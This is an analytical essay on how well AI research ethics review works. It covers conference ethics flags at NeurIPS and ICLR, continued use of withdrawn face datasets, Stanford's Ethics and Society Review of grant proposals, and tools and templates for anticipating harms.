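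Most flagged papers never reach this stage, and their authors have less reason to engage. In 2021, authors replied to 140 of 452 NeurIPS ethics reviews (31%). If that total includes the public reviews that Liu and colleagues read, authors replied to 58% of the public reviews and about 24% of the private ones. The private reviews all concerned rejected or withdrawn papers. Some of them probably raised no problem that needed a reply, and some arrived after authors had given up on the paper.

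### Why flagged papers did worse

Authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers from NeurIPS 2021, compared with 20% of all submissions. The conference accepted 16% of flagged papers and 25.6% of all submissions. The gap in acceptance was wider among reviewed papers, because the overall figure includes papers that NeurIPS rejected for formatting errors or that authors withdrew before review.

These figures do not show that the flags caused the rejections. About 42 of the 265 flagged papers were accepted, compared with about 68 expected at the overall acceptance rate, but NeurIPS attributed only one of those 26 missing acceptances to ethics. Papers that reviewers flagged out of dislike or for suspected plagiarism would have done badly even without a flag. Authors also often withdraw papers after poor technical reviews.

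An ethics flag can still hurt a paper's chances without appearing in the official reason for rejection. Reviewers lowered their scores for the first DukeMTMC paper, which would probably have been rejected if the area chair had not intervened.

The experiment in which two committees reviewed the same papers could help separate these explanations. In 39 cases, only one committee flagged the paper, so the organisers could check whether that committee was also more likely to reject it. Even if it was, reviewers who already disliked a paper might have been more likely to flag it.

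### Following papers after rejection

A rejected paper often reappears elsewhere, where its authors no longer answer to the reviewer who flagged it. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examines what authors change before then. It studies ICLR because ICLR publishes all submissions and their reviews, while NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree.

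| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| ICLR submissions, 2021 to 2026 | 47,893 |
| Flagged by a reviewer | 2,498 |
| Flagged, then rejected or withdrawn | 1,857 |
| Traced to a later public version | 446 |

The number of flags rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026; the 2021 data did not include them. Tracing the papers took a lot of work because authors often change the title, the abstract or even the list of co-authors. Nishi and colleagues searched a database of scholarly works and found 6,618 possible matches. They narrowed these to 601, read each pair of papers and kept the 446 they were confident about.

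For each pair, they located the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They then put the pair into one of five categories:

| Change related to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None observed | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

Procedures include consent, oversight, access to data and terms of release. Methods include data, models, evaluations and the design of experiments. If a reviewer flagged the student's face dataset, adding a paragraph on surveillance would count as a change of wording. Restricting access to the photographs would count as a change of procedure, and deleting the pictures of children would count as a change of method.

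The last three categories contain 76 papers, or 17%. Their authors had, for example, removed identifying information, obtained consent or IRB review, added safety evaluations, or changed who could get the data.

### Concessions that disappeared

Comparing two versions of a paper shows what changed but not why, so Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers, including 11 with an apparent change to the research and eight with none. They found that authors often replied to ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions that did not appear in the later version of the paper.

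The timing of peer review gives authors a reason to behave this way. A reviewer can raise a paper's score while the discussion is open, so authors have an incentive to agree with her, but she has no further say once the paper is rejected. The next conference appoints new reviewers, who may not know about the concern and, because flags are unreliable, may well not raise it again. Suppose the student promises an ICLR reviewer that she will delete the children's pictures, and ICLR then rejects her paper for weak experiments. She could spend the next two months on the experiments and submit the paper to ICML with every photograph still in the dataset.

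She may have been sincere when she made the promise. In most of the 25 histories, only one of three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, and the others discussed technical problems. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6, while reviewers who had not flagged it gave it a 4 or a 5. An author who wants the paper accepted next time would sensibly start with the objections of the reviewers who scored it lowest. Other authors never accepted the ethical criticism and treated it as a disagreement about their field's customs.

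Nishi and colleagues invited 25 researchers to interviews, and three accepted. One had mostly added tables and metrics, and said reviews are "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip".

The remaining participant described peer review as "really about an editorial process", but had also recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation. That is substantial new research, so it fits poorly with the conclusion that authors mainly change their presentation. The quoted remarks are also mostly about peer review in general. They suggest that authors resist reviewers' criticism of any kind, and may resist ethical criticism no more than other criticism.

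### How far to trust the 17%

Nishi and colleagues had no comparison group of papers without flags. Authors improve papers between submissions for many reasons, and some would have added a safety evaluation without a flag. If, say, 10% of similar unflagged papers had such changes, flags would account for only seven of the 17 percentage points.

The coding could also make authors look more responsive than they were, because it relied on what papers reported. If a paper mentions consent only in its second version, the researchers may have obtained it before writing the first. Nishi and colleagues describe six of the 25 review histories as cases of "pre-existing practices".

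However, the table may undercount changes because it leaves out abandoned projects. The researchers found no later version for 1,411 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers. Most of those authors may have moved on because of technical criticism or a new job. But if even 5% dropped the project because of the ethics flag, that would add about 70 changes, almost as many as the 76 in the table. The sample also leaves out the roughly 640 flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors had more reason to cooperate.

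Four researchers coded the papers and met regularly to agree on standards, but they do not report how often two of them independently put the same paper in the same category. Changes in wording can be hard to distinguish from changes in procedure, for instance when authors promise to review requests for their data but have not yet released any. Moving 20 papers from "mainly wording" to one of the research categories would raise the 17% to about 22%.

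Many of these authors also received no ethics review, because ICLR gave low-scoring papers little priority for it in 2023. For those papers, the flag might have been only a ticked box and a sentence or two from a technical reviewer. The 17% is therefore a poor guide to how authors respond to advice from an expert in privacy or law.

Some authors were right to change nothing, because the flag was a mistake. If, for example, a third of the flagged papers in the ICLR sample were flagged by mistake, roughly as at NeurIPS in 2021, and none of these were among the 76 with research changes, then authors changed their research for 76 of about 297 papers with a genuine concern, or 26%.

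The result depends heavily on that assumption. In the 2022 NeurIPS datasets track, 50 of the 81 flagged papers had no apparent ethical issue, and the same error rate at ICLR would raise the figure from 17% to about 45%. The figure would stay at 17% if authors changed their research as often after mistaken flags as after justified ones.

The reviewer may also have wanted only a change of wording, as reviewers often did at NeurIPS in 2021. In that case, an author who adds a discussion of the problem has done what the reviewer asked, even though Nishi and colleagues do not count it as a change to the research. The 217 papers with no observed change are more worrying, but that group also probably contains most of the mistaken flags.

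Even with these corrections, most authors who resubmitted a flagged paper probably kept the same methods and procedures. The study cannot show how many should have made changes, or how many of the 76 did so because of the flag.

### Datasets that researchers kept using

Another way to observe researchers' behaviour is to see whether they keep using withdrawn datasets. There is less doubt that the concern was genuine than with an ethics flag, and a reader can usually check whether a paper uses the data. DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of about ten million pictures of 100,000 people, both disappeared from their official websites in 2019. Duke had found that DukeMTMC's creators violated IRB requirements. Critics of MS-Celeb-1M had pointed out that Microsoft took the pictures from the internet without consent, and that some of the people included as celebrities were private individuals.

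For both DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined about a fifth of the papers that cited the dataset or its derivatives. In papers published in 2020, the researchers counted 73 uses of DukeMTMC and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M. If the sample was typical, the totals for that year were about 365 and 270. The totals may be higher, because the researchers could not find every derivative.

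Most of these papers used derivatives, which are datasets or models that other researchers made from the originals. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan's *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down* had earlier found at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after the withdrawal, at least 116 of them through derivatives. If the student took her face dataset offline after a year, another laboratory's cropped and relabelled copy could circulate for much longer.

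Some authors may not have known that anything was wrong with the datasets they used. Microsoft said it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over", and one of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in a student newspaper. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) examined six datasets that their creators had fully or partly withdrawn. Only the creators of Tiny Images had publicly asked researchers to stop using the data and delete their copies. Someone uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to a file-sharing site less than two months after Microsoft removed it.

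Ignorance cannot explain all of the continued use. Researchers also want to compare new methods with older ones on the same data, so each paper that uses a withdrawn dataset gives later researchers another reason to use it. Yet the two NeurIPS papers replaced DukeMTMC within months once they had to, which suggests that for them, at least, the dataset was convenient rather than necessary.

Later evidence is mixed. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022. Peng and colleagues had found 21 collections of code with models trained on it, but the two teams searched differently, so the drop may not be real. DukeMTMC was still one of the two most widely used datasets among the studies in *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025), which notes that Duke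 had retracted it. According to *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a derivative of MS-Celeb-1M with 5.8 million images remained available, although two leading computer vision conferences now caution authors against using retracted data.

*How Private is Private?* (2026), a study of methods for disguising faces in images, uses that same derivative. It states that its sources collected pictures without individual consent, and it distributes lists of image names and code instead of the pictures, which avoids creating another copy. The team had plainly noticed the ethical problem, but it still used the photographs.

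Other researchers do check whether datasets have been withdrawn. *Instruct-ReID* (2023), a re-identification project, reports reviewing every dataset to make sure none had been. *NEVIS'22* (2022), a collection of 100 computer vision tasks, removed all the datasets its creators knew had been withdrawn. NeurIPS made such checks easier in 2022 by giving authors and reviewers a list of withdrawn datasets.

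Publishers can also act after publication, as they did with a dataset of more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces. A retired engineer had downloaded the photographs from websites, many about autism, so that others could train software to recognise autistic children. When a user of Kaggle, which hosted the dataset, questioned the lack of consent, the engineer replied that the images were publicly available.

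Kaggle had removed the dataset by May 2022, but the engineer uploaded it elsewhere. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* reports that at least 90 publications cite a version of it, though some may predate the removal. Springer Nature decided to retract 38 publications, partly over consent and partly because nobody could confirm which children were autistic.

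### Should authors disclose earlier flags?

Nishi and colleagues propose requiring authors who resubmit a paper to tell the new conference, in confidence, about any earlier ethics flag. Authors would name the type of concern and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. The conference could then ask an independent ethics reviewer to look into the concern, without revealing the earlier reviews, scores or conference to the technical reviewers or area chair. If the student dropped her promise about the children's pictures, she would have to either defend that decision or hide the flag.

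Secrecy matters because knowing that a paper was rejected can bias reviewers. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) asked 133 novice reviewers, mostly graduate students at leading American universities, each to review one of 19 papers. They told a randomly chosen group that a similar conference had already rejected the paper. Those reviewers scored papers 0.78 points lower than the others on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). More experienced reviewers might react less strongly, and the experiment did not involve ethics flags. But under the proposal, the ethics reviewer would know that someone had already raised a concern, and might be more inclined to find one.

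Authors might also have to answer the same mistaken flag at one conference after another. The extra reviews would be a lot of work too. If three quarters of the 1,100 papers flagged at ICLR in 2026 were resubmitted to another conference, it would need about 165 ethics reviewers reading five papers each, even with only one reviewer per paper.

Enforcement would also be difficult. Organisers could check ICLR's public records, but most rejected NeurIPS and ICML papers stay private, so organisers would have to get records from those conferences or trust authors to disclose past reviews. Authors have shown little interest in doing so voluntarily. ICFP, a programming-languages conference, let authors upload old reviews but dropped the option in 2020 because nobody had used it the year before.

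Compulsory disclosure has precedents, however. In 2020, NeurIPS required authors whose papers had previously been rejected to declare what they had changed, and IJCAI, another AI conference, required them to attach their old reviews. Adding a question about ethics flags would be a small change.

The proposal would be fairer if it covered only flags that an ethics reviewer had confirmed. Authors would not have to defend themselves against a carelessly ticked box, and fewer extra reviews would be needed. ICLR would first have to send many more of its flagged papers to ethics reviewers, including the weak ones it has tended to leave out, because those are the most likely to be submitted to another conference.

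## Does asking before the work is done change the project?

Conference reviewers see research late, and most authors who resubmitted a flagged ICLR paper kept their methods. A funder can ask about harm while the plan is still easy to change, and withhold the money until the researchers answer. Stanford has done this since 2020 through its Ethics and Society Review (ESR), starting with grants from its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the ESR, chose grants because researchers often seek funding, which gives the university a rare chance to influence their plans.

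### How the ESR works

1. Researchers submit a statement with their grant proposal, often about a page long. In one part, they describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to other parts of the world. In the other, they say what principles their field should follow to reduce those risks, and which design decisions put the principles into practice.
2. HAI judges the proposals on merit and passes on only those it wants to fund.
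3. At least two panellists read each proposal. One knows the general field and the other brings a different perspective. The panel has included computer scientists, philosophers, historians, sociologists and medical researchers. Each reader writes comments and rates her concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects.
4. All researchers receive the comments, but not the ratings. Some can go ahead at once. Others must reply, and the exchange continues by email or in a meeting until the panel is satisfied. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page, this takes one to two weeks, and the replies can include commitments to specific measures.
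5. The panel makes a recommendation to HAI, which takes the final decision and releases the money.

The part about design decisions was a response to early statements in which researchers named a problem and then argued that it was unlikely. If the student and her supervisor applied for a grant to build the face dataset, they would have to write that a stalker might use it and also explain, for instance, how they would ask people for consent or who could download the photographs. But copying pictures from public pages costs very little, so they could build the dataset without a grant, and the panel would never hear of it.

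### The first-year evaluation

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. It asked all six large-grant teams and ten of the seed-grant teams to respond further, three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41 proposals.

On 26 of the 35 seed projects, panellists raised issues the researchers had not written about. On two projects, they brought up the use of public data without the knowledge of the people who created it, which none of the 35 statements discussed. This is also the main problem with the student's photographs. Many of the new issues may have been minor, since the researchers on 18 of the 26 projects did not have to respond.

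Researchers from 23 seed projects answered a survey, and 58% said the ESR had influenced the design of their project. Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. These figures are consistent with 15 of 26 respondents, so a few projects probably sent more than one answer. Among those who had to respond further, the share was 67%, but only ten seed projects were in that group. The survey excluded the six large grants, whose teams had all gone through the longer exchange.

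A researcher could say that the ESR had "influenced" her design after anything from a small adjustment to a new research question. The interviews are more informative, because the interviewers asked for concrete changes. They spoke to 16 researchers from 15 projects:

| Change to the project's design | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Could name a concrete change | 4 |
| Too early to name one, but expected an effect | 6 |
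| No change | 5 |
| Might have changed, but had already collected the data | 1 |

Two of the four described significant changes. An engineer studying well-being in buildings said their team had begun to make privacy its leading research question after a "pretty strong reaction" from the panel. Another changed how the team worked with local experts. These were changes to the research itself, the fifth of the five levels, and they came before the work was finished. Asking at the grant application stage can still be too late, as it was for the researcher who had already collected data.

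Four in 16 is 25%, less than half of 58%, though some of the six who expected an effect may have made changes later. It is somewhat higher than the 17% of resubmitted ICLR papers with research changes, but the difference means little because the ICLR figure comes from comparing two versions of a paper, while the ESR figure comes from a few researchers' own accounts.

Bernstein and colleagues point out that they did not measure researchers' attitudes or habits before the ESR, so they cannot tell how much of what they saw was due to it. A few participants said they had applied for the grant partly because of the ethics process, and such people may have planned the same changes anyway. The interviewers came from outside both the ESR faculty and the funding programme's faculty, which gave researchers less reason to be polite.

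The interviews also suggest why the process may work better than a conference statement. One engineer said his team spent two hours "coming up with bad ways of using this technology" because it did not want to embarrass itself in front of the panel. By contrast, few of the NeurIPS authors surveyed in 2020 thought reviewers had considered their statements.

Some researchers wanted more help than they got. Panellists suggested ways to reduce harm for only six of the 35 seed projects, and suggested potential collaborators for two. A medical researcher said the hard part was judging how important each concern was, and the ESR had not helped with that. Another researcher, who had gone through several rounds, called the last one "busy work" because the questions were never going to change the design.

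### A tutoring system and a stress sensor

The panel had three questions about one of the large grants, which was for AI tutoring systems. Six professors of computer science, education and psychology planned to test the systems online and in schools.

The first was whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The researchers cited evidence that teaching is among the jobs AI is least likely to displace, and committed to designing the tutors for use with a teacher in the room.

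The panel also asked whose data the system would learn from. The researchers put a team member who specialises in inclusive education in charge of this work and promised to test whether the system worked equally well for different groups of students.

The last question was whether a system trained to keep as many students as possible enrolled might concentrate on those who are easiest to keep and neglect the poorer students who drop out most often. The team replied that solving this problem was one of the aims of the research, and agreed to work with experts in educational equity throughout.

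The panel accepted these answers. The promises vary in strength, because an outsider could check whether the software assumes a teacher is present, but "working with experts" could mean almost anything. The panel may not have changed the team's intentions much, since the original statement already described tools that would help teachers do more, and the team already included the specialist in inclusive education. The exchange did add specific commitments about design and testing, which would change the research if the team kept them.

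In a seed project on measuring stress at work, researchers from medicine and electrical engineering wrote that repressive governments and oppressive employers might use their sensors for surveillance. They promised to take privacy seriously but did not say how. When the panel asked for specific design features, they explained how they would protect their data, but not what they could do early in the project to address the risks that would arise once a company sold the technology. They then committed to explaining the privacy-preserving parts of their design, and why those parts matter, in every paper from the project.

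The panel considered this promise enough for the level of risk. Bernstein and colleagues see it as a way for researchers at a prominent university to influence how others build such sensors. That could happen, but employers can buy a stress sensor without reading the papers. The promise was mostly about what the papers would say, more so than the tutoring team's promises were, although the researchers made it before writing any papers.

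### Five years of reviews, but no check on the promises

By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million in total, from over 250 researchers. Stanford HAI (2024) reported these figures in response to a request from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for advice on research ethics. The risks that came up most often in HAI projects were bias (80% of projects), deliberate misuse (61%), worsening inequality (60%) and loss of privacy (45%).

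One team planned software to predict how toxic new chemicals would be. While reading the examples in the ESR's instructions, the researchers realised that someone could use their tool to design poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor who used it, and the panel encouraged them to do more. They then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and voluntarily went back to the ESR. This led the ESR to develop a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

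This is the best example of researchers doing more than the process required. The instructions prompted the team to notice the danger, but its members returned for more advice without being required to. The example doesn't show whether they would spot a comparable danger in their next project without instructions. Stanford HAI says the ESR also influences researchers' future work, but offers no data to support this.

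Neither the first-year evaluation nor the 2024 submission reports how many commitments researchers kept. Bernstein and colleagues planned to ask for a short update in each project's yearly grant report, which would at least remind researchers of what they had promised. An independent check would be better and not very expensive. Someone could read the tutoring team's papers for tests on different groups of students, and the stress-sensing team's papers for an explanation of the privacy features. The ESR has been reviewing grants for several years, so it must have many finished projects to check.

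### Researchers in companies

Researchers in companies may never apply for a grant, so a process like the ESR cannot reach them. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 researchers, nearly all at technology companies. Many believed their research affected society only if it went into a product. They often did not know whether a product team would use it, and had little say if one did, so they left the product team to deal with any harms.

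Some of those teams moved too fast for warnings to reach them. One researcher said that by the time they published a paper on the limitations of an image-captioning model, the product team had already built the model into new features to meet its quarterly goal. Another researcher's group was uneasy about releasing a vision algorithm that recognised only two genders, but felt pressure from a product manager to hurry.

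Junior researchers were especially reluctant to speak up. One was working on software that swaps faces in images and had thought, without any prompting, about its misuse, particularly by users under 18. He kept quiet because he didn't want to be a "buzz killer" when his manager was excited. More training in anticipating harms would not have solved that problem.

Others would have benefited from training. All but two of the 25 researchers interviewed confused harm to society with research integrity or the protection of study participants. A computational biologist could think only of bioweapons, and dismissed that risk because they are hard to build and the government would notice. A researcher at a financial company thought regulation and the company's security and legal teams would deal with any problems. When they worked through a draft form with the interviewers, both identified ways people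 could accidentally misuse their research.

Deng and colleagues developed that form into a template through seven versions, with advice from the 25 researchers and 16 experts on responsible computing, most of whom had worked with impact assessments. The template's 16 questions cover the project and its intended uses, the people it could affect, its benefits and harms, and ways to reduce the harms. Researchers consider harm from intended use, accidental misuse and deliberate abuse separately. The student could list the charity that trusts a false match as accidental misuse, and the stalker as deliberate abuse. Researchers then judge how likely and how serious each harm is, and write down who should deal with it.

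Fifteen research interns at a large American technology company tried the template for a week on their current projects. They spent an average of 81 minutes on it, and 11 went back to it at least once. This test was more realistic than the classroom test in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), where teams filled in similar forms for hypothetical chatbots.

Fourteen of the 15 thought the template could help them draft an impact statement, and 12 said it had convinced them, or convinced them further, that they should consider the harms of their research. But eight did not agree that they would use it again, mainly because it was too long or did not suit their field. An intern working on reinforcement learning theory found most of the impact questions irrelevant.

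An intern developing technology for blind people had assumed it could do no harm, but planned to change the design after finding some unintended consequences. This is the only specific plan to alter a system that Deng and colleagues report from the test, and they did not follow up with the interns. They had no comparison group, and they chose not to analyse what the interns had written, to avoid revealing unpublished research. The results therefore show that most interns found the template useful, but not whether they identified harms they would otherwise have missed.

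### Tools that produce longer lists of harms

Several teams have built software that suggests harms to people planning or building a system. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that takes a planned use of AI and generates possible harms for each group of people involved. *RiskLens* (2026) describes ExploreGen, which generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by risk level under the EU's AI Act. Researchers have tested three other tools by counting how many harms or other consequences people listed.

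Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) tested *BLIP*, a searchable catalogue of the undesirable consequences of technology, which a language model had extracted from magazine articles. It is close to the collection of past mistakes that researchers had asked Do and colleagues for. Nine computer scientists first listed all the consequences they could think of in their own field, such as social media or virtual reality, and averaged 6.1. Searching online added 3.9, and then using BLIP added another 7.0.

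Participants always used BLIP last, after they had used up their obvious ideas, so the order probably worked against it. However, no participants used a different source in the third round for comparison. Participants could also take consequences straight from BLIP's summaries, so the result mainly shows that BLIP contained consequences they had not thought of. Nobody tested what they could list afterwards without it.

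In a second BLIP study, six doctoral students found an average of 7.7 articles each that were relevant to their own projects, in about 13 minutes. One was adding users' preferences to a model that handles images and text, and had not expected this to have any bad consequences. After reading that too much personalisation might reduce creativity, he said his team should perhaps think more about the feature, which falls short of changing the design. Three of the six were unsure whether they would use BLIP again, and saw these problems as peripheral to their technical work. One, a roboticist, did not feel qualified to address economic inequality.

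The best test of learning among these studies is in *Farsight*, by Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024). Farsight works alongside the software in which people write prompts for AI applications. It shows them news reports about similar applications that went wrong, and suggests possible uses, people who might be affected and harms. The test had 42 participants at Google, mostly software engineers and product managers. Each did three exercises in one session:

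1. They listed possible harms from a tool that shortens emails, without any help.
2. They listed harms from software that detects toxic text, using Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite or a written guide. Fourteen people used each.
3. They listed harms from a tool that summarises articles, again without help.

Between the first and third exercises, the average number of harms people identified rose by 2.4 among those who had used Farsight and by 3.0 among those who had used Farsight Lite. It fell by 0.1 among those who had used the guide. Nobody had any help in the third exercise, so the Farsight and Farsight Lite users had learned something they could apply to a new case. Many people had begun by asking how the software could fail. After using Farsight, more of them asked who would use the software and whom it might affect indirectly.

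It is unclear whether the effect lasts, because participants did the third exercise soon after the second and on a tool similar to the first. Seven raters judged the harms on the longer lists to be, on average, about as likely and as severe as those listed before. But the raters barely agreed with one another (kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity), so they could easily have missed a difference in quality. Farsight's designers also did not measure whether anyone went on to build a safer application. One participant said he would reconsider whether the toxicity detector was worth developing at all, but the detector was part of an exercise, not his own project.

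Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, compared teams with and without an AI assistant. Fifty-four people took part in ten workshops, on either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating kidneys to patients. The assistant could give hints, group ideas and find real incidents. The teams produced these totals:

| System | Type of idea | Without AI | With AI |
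|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Benefits | 29 | 68 |
| Chatbot | Risks | 80 | 96 |
| Chatbot | Ways to reduce risks | 54 | 78 |
| Kidney allocation | Benefits | 27 | 33 |
| Kidney allocation | Risks | 42 | 46 |
| Kidney allocation | Ways to reduce risks | 29 | 59 |

Govers and colleagues report that teams with AI produced 48% more ideas for the chatbot and 22% more for kidney allocation, though the kidney totals in the table give 41%. The increase in risks alone was smaller, at 20% for the chatbot and 10% for kidney allocation. Raters judged the chatbot risks from teams with AI more plausible and more severe, but no more original. Ratings of plausibility and severity did not differ significantly for the kidney system.

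The ten workshops covered ten combinations of system, brainstorming method and AI help, apparently with only one team for each. A single talkative team could therefore account for much of any difference between combinations.

The most worrying result is that participants with AI help were less anxious about being responsible for the chatbot (1.8 against 2.5 on a five-point scale) and more comfortable using it or recommending it to a friend (2.7 against 2.0). The chatbot was the same for everyone, so a longer list of risks and remedies may reassure people before anyone has made the system safer. Feeling reassured may still be reasonable if the participants had found good ways to reduce the risks.

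None of these tests measured whether researchers changed the design of their projects. A test of that would have researchers use a tool on their own projects, then compare their plans, and later their results, with those of a group without the tool. The student might agree with all 20 harms on a list from such a tool and still publish all the photographs. A shorter list would be more useful if it led her to ask for consent.

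### Cost, delay and academic freedom

Early review takes time from busy people. At least two panellists read each proposal, so the ESR's first 160 proposals required at least 320 readings, mostly by professors. Bernstein and colleagues think a first check by staff, postdocs or graduate students could roughly halve the professors' work, because many projects carry little risk.

Researchers seem to find the extra work acceptable. Everyone who answered the survey was willing to go through the ESR again, though 37% of those who had not had to respond further would repeat it only if required. Nearly all the interviewees said they would not have time for a more demanding process.

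Larger funders could add questions about harm to their existing reviews. Stanford HAI suggests that the NSF ask about harm in the broader-impacts section of applications, and expects that adding one or two suitable experts to an existing panel would take less time than setting up a separate process. According to Deng and colleagues, a US government task force recommended in 2023 that reviewers consider societal impacts when researchers apply to use a proposed public resource for AI research. Neither recommendation is evidence that asking applicants about harm changes what they do.

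The ESR's exchange takes one or two weeks, a short delay for a project that may last years. The delay matters more when a funder has already set its timetable, so Bernstein and colleagues advise allowing for it from the start. It would be harder on a company team that has to release something every quarter, but the image-description case shows the risk of getting a warning only after release.

The objection about academic freedom is harder to answer. One engineer feared that funders would end up choosing projects by a combined score for scientific merit and social good. Another believed that dangerous possibilities need more research, because someone will pursue them anyway. Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers can look for money elsewhere. That is true while the ESR covers only a few grants, but they acknowledge that it would not be if most funders adopted the same process. They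 propose that the panel publish its principles, so that researchers know in advance what it will ask for.

Eleven of the 16 researchers interviewed thought, to varying degrees, that the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, although five of them wanted rejection only after a serious attempt to improve the project. Engineers were more hesitant. A medical researcher argued that the panel should not have much authority unless it also takes some of the blame when a project it approved does harm.

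The panel was lenient in its first year. At least one member wanted to veto several projects, but the panel supported all 41, and HAI could have overruled it anyway. This leniency makes the threat to academic freedom look small, but it also raises the concern that researchers can satisfy the panel with promises that require little of them. Checking whether they kept those promises would address that concern without giving the panel more power to stop research.
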